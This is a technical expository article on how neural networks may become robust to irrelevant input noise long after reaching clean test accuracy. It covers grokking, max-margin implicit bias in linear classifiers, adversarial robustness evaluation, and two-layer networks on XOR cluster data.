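# Delayed robustness to input noise after generalisation in overparameterised neural networks

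## What it means to become robust to irrelevant inputs late in training

Delayed robustness is a pattern in neural network training in which accuracy on altered inputs rises long after accuracy on ordinary test inputs has levelled off. The alterations affect parts of the input that are irrelevant to the right answer, such as sensor noise in a photograph of a dog. A network can label new photographs correctly even though its output still depends on the noise. Researchers disagree about whether further training removes this dependence, and the evidence is mixed. It comes from exactly solvable linear models, theorems about small networks, experiments on artificial data, and long training runs on images and text.

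### Scores, losses and spare capacity

The simplest classifier chooses between two labels, +1 and −1. It turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into a single number f(x), the score. The sign of the score gives the predicted label, and its size shows how far the prediction is from flipping. A linear classifier multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network computes many similar sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear function between layers.

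Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, a measure of error on the training examples. For two labels, the usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the network's score. A score of magnitude 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if its sign is correct and about 3.05 if its sign is wrong. The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep changing after the network classifies every training example correctly, and any delayed robustness must develop during this later period.

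Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test examples, drawn from the same distribution as the training set, that the network classifies correctly. Perturbed accuracy is the same share after the test inputs are changed. The two can differ because modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters or input dimensions to fit any labelling of the training set, including a random one. Many different settings of the weights therefore fit the training set perfectly, and they can differ greatly in how they classify other inputs. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is a common way to favour settings with small weights.

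### Grokking

The idea that something important can happen after a network has fitted its training data owes much to an accident. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* recounts that an OpenAI researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. The network had already memorised its training examples but was failing on new ones, and when someone next checked, it was getting the new ones right.

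Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round as on a clock with 97 hours. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on half the table and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

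The run with the million-step delay used no weight decay, so weight decay is not a precondition for grokking. On another task, however, weight decay more than halved the training data that the network needed, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. The delay also depended on the amount of training data. When the training set held around 25–30% of the table for that second task, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With plentiful data, the training and test curves tended to rise together.

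Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, divide grokking into memorisation, a plateau, and generalisation, and find no agreed explanation for the plateau. One popular explanation is that weight decay moves the network from a memorising solution with large weights to a generalising one with smaller weights. They cite evidence against this from experiments in which networks grokked even though the training procedure made the weights larger.

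A single test curve combines several events. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) separates fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high test accuracy. In the simple model it analyses, the weight on the useful feature can be almost right while leftover weight on irrelevant inputs still reduces test accuracy. Once there is too little leftover weight to hurt test accuracy, it might keep shrinking or stay the same. If it keeps shrinking, robustness could lag behind generalisation, as generalisation lags behind memorisation.

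Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) were the first to report delayed robustness, in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They asked whether a network that shows no delay on its test set might show one on other samples. Networks had not shown grokking on standard image test sets, according to *Training Neural Networks to Grok* in Communications of the ACM, so the team tried images altered to cause mistakes. By November 2026, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) had described the late gain in robustness as a third phase of training, after memorisation and generalisation, in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*.

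Robustness does not always develop after generalisation. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) compares a network's internal responses to clean images and to corrupted versions of them. In the layers nearest the input, the two responses were most similar early in training and became less similar as standard training continued.

### Noise in labels and noise in inputs

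"Noise" has two meanings in this literature. Label noise means wrong labels in the training set, such as a cat labelled "dog". Input noise means variation in the input that is unrelated to the label. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial data that separates the two. Each input is one of four cluster centres plus random noise in every dimension, and the centre determines the correct label. A separate step then flips an adjustable fraction of the labels without changing the inputs. When a network fits the flipped labels perfectly and still predicts clean test data almost optimally, researchers call the result benign overfitting. The term describes accuracy on clean data, so it does not establish whether the network is robust.

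Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* that input noise has received less theoretical attention than label noise. They replaced 80% of the pixels in training images with random values, left the labels unchanged, and still got about 70% accuracy or better on clean test images. When they also corrupted the test images, training on images with about the same level of corruption worked best, and training on clean images worked less well. Learning from noisy inputs and withstanding noise at test time are therefore separate abilities. Delayed robustness concerns the second, in networks whose training data has not been deliberately corrupted.

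A signal feature is an input direction that carries information about the label, such as the line joining two cluster centres. A noise feature is an input direction that is independent of the label in the data distribution. Both are defined as directions because a single pixel can carry some signal and some noise. A noise feature can still identify individual training examples. In high dimensions, the noise in one example is almost at right angles to the noise in every other, a property called near-orthogonality, so a network can raise its score on one training example by adding weight along that example's noise, with almost no effect on the rest. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Contamination* that two-layer networks can learn features uncorrelated with the label alongside the predictive ones, and then fail when the distribution of inputs shifts.

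Irrelevant inputs come in two kinds, and training acts on them quite differently.

Some dimensions never vary in the training data, like a corner pixel that is black in every image. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied this case by placing all the data on a linear subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a neuron's first-layer weights by a combination of the training inputs. Those inputs have no component outside the subspace, so the weights there keep their random starting values however long training lasts. Clean test inputs have no component there either, so these weights don't affect clean accuracy. Melamed and colleagues proved that a small change to the input in those directions can still flip the prediction when there are enough unused dimensions. Real images come close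 to this situation. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 86 directions account for 90% of the variance. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights can make the network more robust in the unused directions. Weight decay shrinks the unused weights by the same fraction at every step, so robustness in these directions can improve independently of clean accuracy.

Other dimensions, such as the random part of Xu and colleagues' clusters or the grain in a photograph, vary from example to example without relation to the label. Each training example pulls the weights on these dimensions towards its own noise, and this pull may persist after the network generalises. A finding about dimensions that never vary therefore does not apply to them.

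### Three tests

How robust a network looks depends on who or what chooses the change, and on which inputs may change.

The mildest test randomly alters the noise dimensions, either by redrawing them or by amplifying them. Redrawing the noise in test examples does not change average accuracy, because the new examples come from the same distribution. Redrawing it in training examples is more informative, because a drop in accuracy shows that the network relied on the particular noise values it was trained on. Amplifying the noise takes inputs outside the training distribution and reveals noise weights whose effect is too small to detect on ordinary test examples.

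A harsher test is to find the worst change to the noise dimensions while keeping the signal fixed. This measures reliance on noise most directly, but it requires knowing which dimensions are noise, which is possible for artificial data but rarely for photographs.

For photographs and text, researchers usually test robustness by looking for the worst change to the whole input, which can alter the signal as well as the noise. If the permitted change is large enough to turn one class into the other, even a classifier that ignores the noise will fail, so failure alone does not show that a classifier uses the noise.

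Both worst-case tests need a limit on the size of the change and a way to search within it. The limit often applies to each input number separately (for example, no pixel may change by more than ε) and sometimes to the overall length of the change. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues established as a benchmark in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD repeatedly computes how the loss responds to each input number, moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any number that has passed the limit back to it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points and found that it kept reaching similar losses, so they treated PGD as close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

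PGD can fail to find adversarial inputs that exist, so it provides evidence of robustness only to the extent that the search was competent. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes of failure. A fixed step size may suit one network and not another, and when a network's scores are very large, the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero, which gives the search no direction to follow. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks without any tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores; a different gradient-based attack called FAB; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 published models, and the figure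 fell by more than 10% for 13 of them. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum standard. Humayun and colleagues used PGD for the first report of delayed robustness, whereas Fahradyan and colleagues also report late gains under AutoAttack.

### A classifier with 400 noise inputs

These tests can give very different results, even for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier has one signal input, equal to +3 for one class and −3 for the other, with a weight of 1. It also has 400 noise inputs, each with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a weight of 0.05. Each noise input has little effect on its own, but together their weights have a norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of √(400 × 0.05²) = 1. The noise therefore adds a random amount with standard deviation 1 to a score that would otherwise be 3 on the correct side of zero.

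The classifier errs when the noise pushes the score more than three standard deviations the wrong way, which happens about 0.13% of the time, so clean accuracy is about 99.87%. Tripling the noise reduces that margin to one standard deviation, and the error rises to about 16%.

If every noise input shifts by 0.15 in whichever direction hurts classification, the 400 small effects add up to 400 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 3. This cancels the signal and brings the score of an average example to zero, where the classifier does no better than chance. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel one another and move the score by only about 0.15. The worst-case change is therefore 20 times the random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of noise inputs, so it increases with the dimension.

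The same arithmetic for other noise weights shows what each test would register if training gradually removed them.

| Weight on each noise input | Clean error | Error with noise tripled | Worst-case shift per noise input that cancels an average score | Worst-case shift per input, signal included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 31% | 0.075 | 0.073 |
| 0.05 | 0.13% | 16% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.025 | about 1 in a billion | 2.3% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
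| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 3 |

On a test set of 10,000 examples, halving the noise weights from 0.1 to 0.05 removes about 650 errors. Halving them again removes the last dozen or so, after which clean accuracy cannot improve further. But the second halving also cuts the error under tripled noise from 16% to 2.3%, and most of the gain against worst-case shifts is still to come. A steady decline in the noise weights would therefore look like delayed robustness, even without a sudden change inside the classifier. If the weights stopped declining at 0.05, the clean accuracy curve would look almost the same.

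Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression*, also found that the choice of test data affects whether grokking appears. Their linear classifier showed no grokking on test data from the training distribution, but it did on test data concentrated near the margin, where a small error in the weights can change the answer.

A network can therefore have high clean accuracy while relying heavily on noise, and some networks provably stay that way. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) showed that on certain clustered data, training leads two-layer networks to solutions that generalise well but are vulnerable to small worst-case changes to the input, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

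## Linear classifiers: why the widest-margin solution keeps the noise

Theory predicts exactly where training a linear classifier leads, so we can work out whether the noise weights disappear by the end. When there are at least as many input dimensions as training examples, the classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly. The weights then keep growing, because the logistic loss never reaches zero. But doubling every weight doubles every score without changing its sign, so the predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

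### Where gradient descent leads

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Its direction keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the ŵ term eventually dominates. The loss has no explicit term for a wide margin, and researchers call this kind of tendency the implicit bias of the training method.

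The weights approach the max-margin direction slowly. After t training steps, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, so if training has run for a thousand steps, the first halving takes a million and the second takes a trillion. This slow convergence could produce delayed robustness, but only if the max-margin solution relies less on noise than earlier classifiers do.

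The theorem holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size. It does not extend to Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In one of Soudry and colleagues' experiments, the weights trained with Adam still pointed away from the max-margin direction after two million passes through the data.

The formula implies a late gain in robustness for input dimensions that never vary in the training data. Their weights stay fixed while the scores grow as log t, so the change in those inputs needed to flip a prediction also grows as log t. For dimensions that vary from example to example, whether robustness improves late depends on how much noise the max-margin solution contains.

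### Two clusters with noise

Each gradient step adds a multiple of every training example to the weights, with the sign of its label. Examples with low scores get larger multiples, because the slope of the loss flattens exponentially as the score rises. Late in training, nearly all of the change comes from the examples closest to the boundary, known as support vectors. The max-margin solution is therefore a weighted sum of them:

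ŵ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0.

Each example brings its own noise into this sum. The noise drops out only if the weighted noise vectors cancel exactly.

A simple case shows how much remains. Let each of n training examples be

xᵢ = yᵢ·μ·e + ξᵢ,

where e is a signal direction of length 1, μ is the distance of each cluster centre from the origin, and ξᵢ is random noise in p other dimensions, with variance 1 in each. When p is much larger than n, the noise vectors are near-orthogonal, each with a squared length of about p. All the examples are then in almost the same position, so they get almost the same weight, and the solution is proportional to their average:

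w = μ·e + (1/n) Σ yᵢ ξᵢ.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this step. If the training examples are close enough to orthogonal and similar in length, the max-margin classifier is a nearly uniform average of the examples, each multiplied by its label.

Multiplying w by a training example gives a score of about μ² + p/n on the correct side. The μ² comes from the signal, and the p/n comes from the example's own noise, which is part of the weights. Noise therefore supplies a fraction (p/n)/(μ² + p/n) of the training margin. A test example has different noise that is not in the weights, so its score averages only μ², with a standard deviation of √(p/n).

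With n = 100, p = 10,000 and μ = 6, training examples score about 136, of which 100 (74%) comes from noise. Test examples score 36 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A test example is misclassified only if its score falls more than 3.6 standard deviations below the mean, so the clean error is about 0.016%. Redrawing the noise in the training examples would cut their average score from 136 to 36 but would reduce accuracy on them by almost nothing.

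The classifier is still fragile. The noise part of its weights has length 10, so a shift of length 3.6 along that direction cancels a typical test point's score of 36 and flips its classification. This shift is small compared with the natural noise in each example, which has length 100. It averages about 0.036 per noise dimension, where the ordinary variation is 1. A random shift of the same length would change the score by only about 0.36.

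These figures depend on an approximation, and the worked example does not meet the formal condition of Frei and colleagues. They require the squared length of the shortest training example to be at least 3n times the largest overlap between two training examples (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). Here the squared length is about 10,000 and a typical overlap is about 100, so the squared length would have to be more than 30,000 to meet the condition.

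*Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) supports the approximation. It showed that, for Gaussian noise, all n training examples become support vectors once the dimension passes about 2n·log n. For 100 examples the threshold is about 920, far below 10,000. The signal adds the same amount to every score, so it does not move this threshold. When every example is a support vector, the max-margin solution gives them all the same score, and linear equations determine the weights. Solving these equations gives a noise share of 73% and a harmful shift of 3.62, compared with 74% and 3.60 under the approximation.

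Training reaches almost the same solution in its first step. If the weights start at zero, every example has a score of zero and the loss has the same slope for all of them, so the first step moves the weights exactly along w, the average of the examples. After that, the examples' scores rise nearly together, so their relative influence hardly changes. All later training raises the harmful shift only from 3.60 to 3.62. In this model, more training increases the scores but barely makes the classifier more robust.

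### When the noise can cancel

If n rises to 10,000 while p and μ stay the same, the formula gives a noise share of 1/37, or about 3%, but the noise vectors are no longer nearly orthogonal in the sense the derivation needs. Although any two of them are still almost at right angles, each one now overlaps slightly with 9,999 others, and together these overlaps change an example's score by about as much as its own noise does. The threshold of Ardeshir and colleagues rises to about 184,000 dimensions, so some examples are no longer support vectors and the solution is no longer a plain average.

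*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) analyses this regime. Its main model has the same two clusters, with no noise along the signal direction. Multiplying every input by its label makes the signal the same constant in every example, so the examples differ only in their noise and all have the same label. The ideal classifier uses the constant and gives the noise no weight.

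Whether gradient descent finds that classifier depends on the ratio of noise dimensions to examples. For large datasets, the critical ratio is 1/2. Above it, some direction in the noise happens to put every training example on the correct side. Using that direction widens the margin, so the noise weights grow logarithmically without limit, at the same rate as the signal weight. Below 1/2, no such direction exists, and the examples can be weighted so that their noise cancels. The noise weights then settle at finite values while the signal weight keeps growing, so the noise's share of the score falls towards zero.

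When the ratio λ is just below 1/2, the noise weights settle at very large values. In a simplified version with two training points, the final noise weight is log(1/(1−2λ))/(2(1−λ)), which is 0.46 at λ = 0.25 and 3.8 at λ = 0.49. If the noise is also strong compared with the signal, the noise weights reach these values quickly, and the signal weight can take arbitrarily long to overtake them. In simulations with 40,000 examples and noise five times as large as the signal, Beck and colleagues saw a marked delay in test accuracy only when λ was just below 1/2.

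That delay is grokking, because clean accuracy rises late. With a stronger signal, clean accuracy is high from the start and the same process can affect robustness alone. The formula that Beck and colleagues derive for the final accuracy also gives the size of the harmful shift, which is μ²/κ, where κ is the widest margin that a weight vector of length 1 could achieve using the noise alone. Combining this with a standard formula for the margin of random Gaussian points gives the following values for μ = 6 and p = 10,000.

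| Training examples | Harmful shift after the first step | Harmful shift in the limit of long training | Noise share of the training margin in that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.60 | 3.62 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 36 | 76 | 0.6% |
| 40,000 | 72 | grows without limit | 0 |

With 10,000 examples, training after the first step more than doubles the shift needed to change the predicted class of a typical test point. With 40,000, the shift keeps growing as log t. These gains would not be visible in clean accuracy, because errors are already extremely rare after one step. Robustness to noise is therefore delayed in this model, where every quantity is known. The effect requires about as many examples as noise dimensions and develops at the same logarithmic rate as the margin.

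It also depends on a signal direction free of noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, including the signal direction, the plain average is already the best classifier. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) shows this for two or more Gaussian clusters of equal size. As a penalty on large weights grows without limit, the error approaches the lowest any method could achieve with the same data. Such a penalty keeps the weights near zero, where every example has the same influence, so with two clusters the classifier points along the average, as it does after one gradient step. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) reports an earlier finding that, for two such clusters, an infinite penalty is best at every ratio of examples to dimensions. Accuracy in this setting depends only on the angle between the weights and the signal,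 so training beyond the first step cannot be expected to reduce reliance on noise.

Small amounts of noise along the signal direction matter less. Beck and colleagues simulated clusters at a ratio of 0.4, with centres 0.2 from the origin. Noise of 0.01 in this direction made little difference. At 0.05 and 0.1, final accuracy stayed below 100% and the test loss eventually rose, although test accuracy still improved late.

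Features from real images may fit neither extreme. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) measured the last-layer features of a trained image network on pictures of planes and cats. The spread along the line joining the class averages differed substantially from the spread in other directions. The paper also proved that penalising large scores raises the critical ratio from 1/2 to 1 when the signal direction is noise-free.

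### Late robustness without dropping noise

Das and colleagues report delayed robustness in a linear classifier trained with far more examples than dimensions. They used 2,000 examples in two dimensions and a million in 1,024. Each input coordinate was uniformly random between −5 and 5, and the label was the sign of the coordinates' sum. They left out points very close to the boundary. Accuracy under a PGD attack rose late in both cases over ten million steps.

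Their theory concerns the bias term b, a constant that the classifier adds to its weighted sum. The best boundary for these data passes through the origin, so b should be zero, but gradient descent adjusts it anyway. Training then goes through three phases:

1. All the examples influence training. The weights turn towards the max-margin direction, and b stays near zero if the classes are equal in size.
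2. The support vectors take over. If one class has more of them, or exerts a stronger pull through them, b moves away from zero. The boundary shifts, and test points close to it are misclassified.
3. The bias levels off while the weights keep growing as log t. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/log t and the errors near the boundary disappear.

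An equation for b describes the last two phases:

db/dt = (1/t)·(A₊·e^(−b) − A₋·e^b),

where A₊ and A₋ are the pulls of the support vectors in the two classes. The bias heads for ½·log(A₊/A₋), so a greater imbalance pushes the boundary further out and lengthens the delay. In the experiments on test points near the boundary, the third phase ran from about 50,000 steps to ten million.

None of this removes a noise feature, because changing b shifts the boundary parallel to itself without changing the weights on the inputs. The analysis also assumes that the weight vector's direction has stopped changing before the second phase begins, so a classifier could go through the last two phases with any amount of weight on noise.

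The bias term also cannot fully explain the PGD result, because Das and colleagues found the same late gain in classifiers without one. In those classifiers, only the direction and size of the weights can change. A change in direction could reduce reliance on noise, but this attack is poorly suited to detecting that. It can change every input number by up to 1, which in 1,024 dimensions shifts the ideal classifier's score by up to √1024 = 32, compared with a typical score of about 3. The ideal classifier would therefore fail on almost every attacked example, so a rise in accuracy under this attack cannot mean that training is approaching it. In two dimensions, the ideal classifier would get 64% of attacked examples right.

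Another possible explanation is that the growing scores stalled the attack, which follows the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This failure, which Croce and Hein identified, may have made the classifier look more robust than it is. It is easy to check for in a linear classifier. If each input can move by ε, the worst possible change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, apart from a small correction where the attack would push an input beyond the range of the data. Recalculating the accuracy curves with this formula would show whether the late gain is real.

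### When a wider margin makes things worse

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) measures reliance on noise more directly. Its test attack changes the input only at right angles to the true weight vector, so the correct answer stays the same. The "noise" in the title means label noise, and the main results use only correct training labels.

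They first studied linear regression, where the task is to predict a number instead of a class. Let P be the error in the estimated weights along the true direction, and let O be the length of the part at right angles to it, which should be zero. The average squared error on clean inputs is P² + O². If an attacker can shift the input by a distance ε at right angles to the truth, the error becomes

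P² + (1 + ε²)·O² + √((8ε²/π)·O²·(P² + O²)).

O matters more under attack. A penalty on large weights prevents an exact fit to the training data. It increases P but reduces O faster. In high dimensions with correct labels, an exact fit therefore gave the lowest clean error, while a positive penalty gave the lowest error under attack. Gradient descent without a penalty ends at the exact fit. Stopping it early acts much like a penalty, so the classical advice to stop early holds here for robustness, even where it fails for clean accuracy.

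Donhauser and colleagues ran classification experiments with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on examples altered to raise its loss. They used 1,000 examples with 8,000 inputs each, and only the first input determined the label. As gradient descent continued, the margin on the altered training examples kept widening, but both clean and robust test error ended well above the levels that early stopping achieved. The attack could change the first input too, which pushed about 8% of the examples across the true boundary and so acted like label noise. They therefore repeated the training with attacks that left the first input alone, and classifiers trained without a penalty still did worse than penalised ones.

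They attribute this to near-orthogonality. While the weights are small, the loss depends mainly on the average margin, which the one informative input can raise for most examples at once. Later, the loss depends on the examples with the smallest margins. Raising those margins means adding weight along each example's own noise, which spreads the weights over many irrelevant inputs. They offer this account as a conjecture, supported by simulations. They prove that a penalty helps but leave a proof for early stopping to future work. Flipping enough training labels to make a perfect fit impossible also reduced the error under attack, but a well-chosen penalty worked better.

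These results apply to the solutions that gradient descent favours. They do not rule out more robust exact fits, as *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) observes.

Label noise can also make a linear classifier use irrelevant inputs, since no signal feature can account for a wrong label. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied data in which the input determines only the probability of each label. For a broad class of such problems, they proved that gradient descent stopped at the right time gets close to the best possible clean accuracy with a number of examples that grows polynomially as the target error shrinks. For any classifier that fits all the training labels, the required number grows exponentially. The right stopping time in their proof depends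 on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

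## Two-layer networks on XOR clusters: learning the signal while memorising noise

With two clusters, a linear classifier learns the signal in its first training step. Xu and colleagues chose data on which no linear classifier works, so a network has to develop its signal features during training. They also flipped some training labels, which a network cannot fit using the signal alone.

### The data and the network

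Examples labelled +1 come from two clusters centred at μ₁ and −μ₁, and examples labelled −1 come from clusters centred at μ₂ and −μ₂. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and have the same length, ‖μ‖. Each of the p input coordinates also contains Gaussian noise with variance 1. The layout resembles XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

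A plain weighted sum classifies exactly 50% of inputs correctly, because it gives x and −x opposite scores even though they have the same correct label. Adding a constant to the score raises the maximum accuracy to only 75%. A good rule classifies an input by whether its component along μ₁ or μ₂ is larger in absolute value. These two directions are the signal features, and the other p − 2 are noise features.

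The network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = Σ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x).

Neuron j is active on an input x if wⱼ·x is positive. On average, half of the output weights aⱼ are +1/√m and the rest are −1/√m. Gradient descent without weight decay trains only the first-layer weights wⱼ on the logistic loss.

The theorem has two main conditions, where n is the number of training examples and C is a large constant:

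- The signal is strong enough: ‖μ‖² ≥ C·n^0.51·√p.
- The dimension is high enough: p ≥ C·n²·‖μ‖². This makes the training examples near-orthogonal, with cosine similarities of at most 2/(Cn²).

It also requires the fraction of flipped labels to be small, the step size α to be at most 1/(Cnp), and the starting weights to be much smaller than the first update to them.

Together, the two main conditions require more than n⁵ dimensions. For 200 examples, they require over 350 billion, even with C = 1. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments with 200 examples, 40,000 dimensions and centres about 35 from the origin, which violates both conditions. The predicted behaviour still appeared, so it can occur outside the conditions assumed in the proof.

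### From memorising to generalising

With high probability, training proceeds as follows.

| Gradient steps | Training labels, including flipped ones | Error on clean test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all fitted | close to 50% |
| about C·n^0.01 to √n | all fitted | at most exp(−c·n^0.99·‖μ‖⁴/p), for some constant c > 0 |
| more than √n | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Under the theorem's conditions, the error in the middle row is practically zero for large n. This is both grokking and benign overfitting. In experiments with 5% of labels flipped, the median test accuracy over 100 runs rose from about 50% to 100% within roughly 15 steps.

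The delay in the theorem is short. Even for a million examples, n^0.01 is only 1.15, so generalisation begins after a nearly constant number of steps. All of this happens before the loss falls noticeably. One step changes a training example's score by at most about αp/n, and the condition on the step size keeps this below 1/n². After √n steps, the scores are still below about n^(−1.5), or 0.0004 for 200 examples, and the loss is almost exactly its starting value of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Training accuracy is perfect because the scores already have the right signs.

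Xu and colleagues also show runs of 5,000 steps, but with a step size 10,000 times smaller. Together, those steps move the weights about half as far as one step of the faster runs, so the slower runs show the same early period in finer detail and provide no evidence about late training.

In the published version, training both layers made little difference. With 2,000 examples, median test accuracy stayed near 90% even with more than ten times as many steps. The paper attributes this to the larger sample, which makes the data less orthogonal. However, the earlier experiment set ‖μ‖ to 2.5√(p/n), so if that formula still applied, the larger n also weakened the signal.

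The delay also occurs without flipped labels. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) used a related XOR task with correct labels, two signal inputs and many small noise inputs. A network with 2,048 neurons fitted the training set by the fifth pass through the data and began to generalise around the 80th.

### Inside the neurons

As in the linear case, every example has the same influence on the first step. Each neuron moves along the sum of the examples that switch it on, each multiplied by its label, and the direction is reversed if the neuron's output weight is negative. Adding up all the neurons gives approximately

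f(x) = (α/8n)·(Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x.

This is the plain average again. The positive and negative neurons together act as a linear classifier because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z.

For the experimental settings, leaving out the factor α/8n, the score of a training example has three main parts:

- The example's own noise contributes about 40,000 towards its recorded label, whether or not that label is correct.
- The signal contributes about 12,500 in a random direction. Opposite clusters with the same label nearly cancel, leaving a typical imbalance of 10 examples, each worth ‖μ‖² = 1,250.
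- Overlap with the noise of other examples contributes about 2,800, also in a random direction.

The first part usually determines the predicted label for a training example, so the network fits the training labels. A test example has only the other two parts, so its score depends mostly on which of two opposite clusters happened to have the larger effect in the training sample. The network labels test examples from that cluster correctly and those from the opposite cluster incorrectly, which gives 50% accuracy.

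The neurons then specialise. Because its starting weights are random, a given neuron activates on slightly more examples from one cluster than from the opposite cluster. The difference is typically around √n. If a positive neuron activates on more examples from the cluster at μ₁, the first step tilts its weights slightly towards μ₁. The neuron then activates on the rest of that cluster too, and the difference becomes proportional to n. From then on, the neuron's component along μ₁ grows steadily.

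When a correctly labelled example from cluster μ₁ activates a negative neuron, training pushes the neuron's weights away from that example until it no longer activates the neuron. Xu and colleagues proved that the average component of negative neurons along μ₁ grows at only about √(log n/n) times the rate for positive neurons, or 3% of that rate for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. Positive neurons therefore come to dominate the response to inputs from ±μ₁, and negative neurons the response to inputs from ±μ₂.

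This process does not remove the memorised noise, because each step still adds whole training examples to the weights, including their noise. The network generalises because the signal parts of many examples now add up instead of cancelling.

### What flipped labels reveal about robustness

A flipped training example from the cluster at μ₁ has the recorded label −1, and the network outputs −1. Redrawing its noise while keeping its centre gives an ordinary test example from that cluster, which the network labels +1 with near certainty. Since only the noise changed, the original noise must have determined the −1 output. With 5% of labels flipped, redrawing the noise in the whole training set would reduce accuracy on the recorded labels from 100% to about 95%.

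The noise includes a small random offset within the plane of the two signal directions, and a complex enough function could use that offset to memorise examples. This network has little scope to do so because its weights are built from whole examples, and the offset has a typical length of about 1.4, compared with 200 for the noise as a whole.

The training scores of correctly labelled examples also depend on noise. In a flipped example, the noise contribution has to outweigh the signal contribution. All examples have nearly equal influence during the period the theorem covers, so a clean example's own noise adds about as much to its score as a flipped example's does. Noise must therefore supply more than half of a typical clean example's training score, and under the theorem's condition on dimension it supplies nearly all of it.

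That new test examples are also fragile is an inference, because the theorem measures only clean accuracy and stops at √n steps. For linear classifiers, the inference can be made exact with an argument from Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*. Suppose a classifier on two clusters has weight a along the signal and a vector z of weights on the noise, and fits k flipped labels. For each flipped example, the noise contribution must exceed the signal contribution, a‖μ‖. Squaring these k inequalities and adding them up gives

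k·a²‖μ‖² < (√p + √k)²·‖z‖²,

where √p + √k is approximately the most that k random noise vectors can stretch z. A shift of length a‖μ‖/‖z‖ along the noise cancels the score of an average test example, and this length must be less than (√p + √k)/√k. With 10,000 noise dimensions and 100 flipped labels, the limit is 11, whereas the natural noise has length 100. The limit applies however long training lasts, provided that the classifier still fits those labels.

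A nonlinear network could instead memorise each flipped example with a narrow spike that leaves other inputs unaffected. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved that networks can do this when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension. They initialised some neurons so that each was active only on a small patch of the sphere. The trained network combines a smooth function with local spikes that fit what the smooth function misses. Typical test points lie outside the spikes, although the gaps between spikes shrink as the training set grows.

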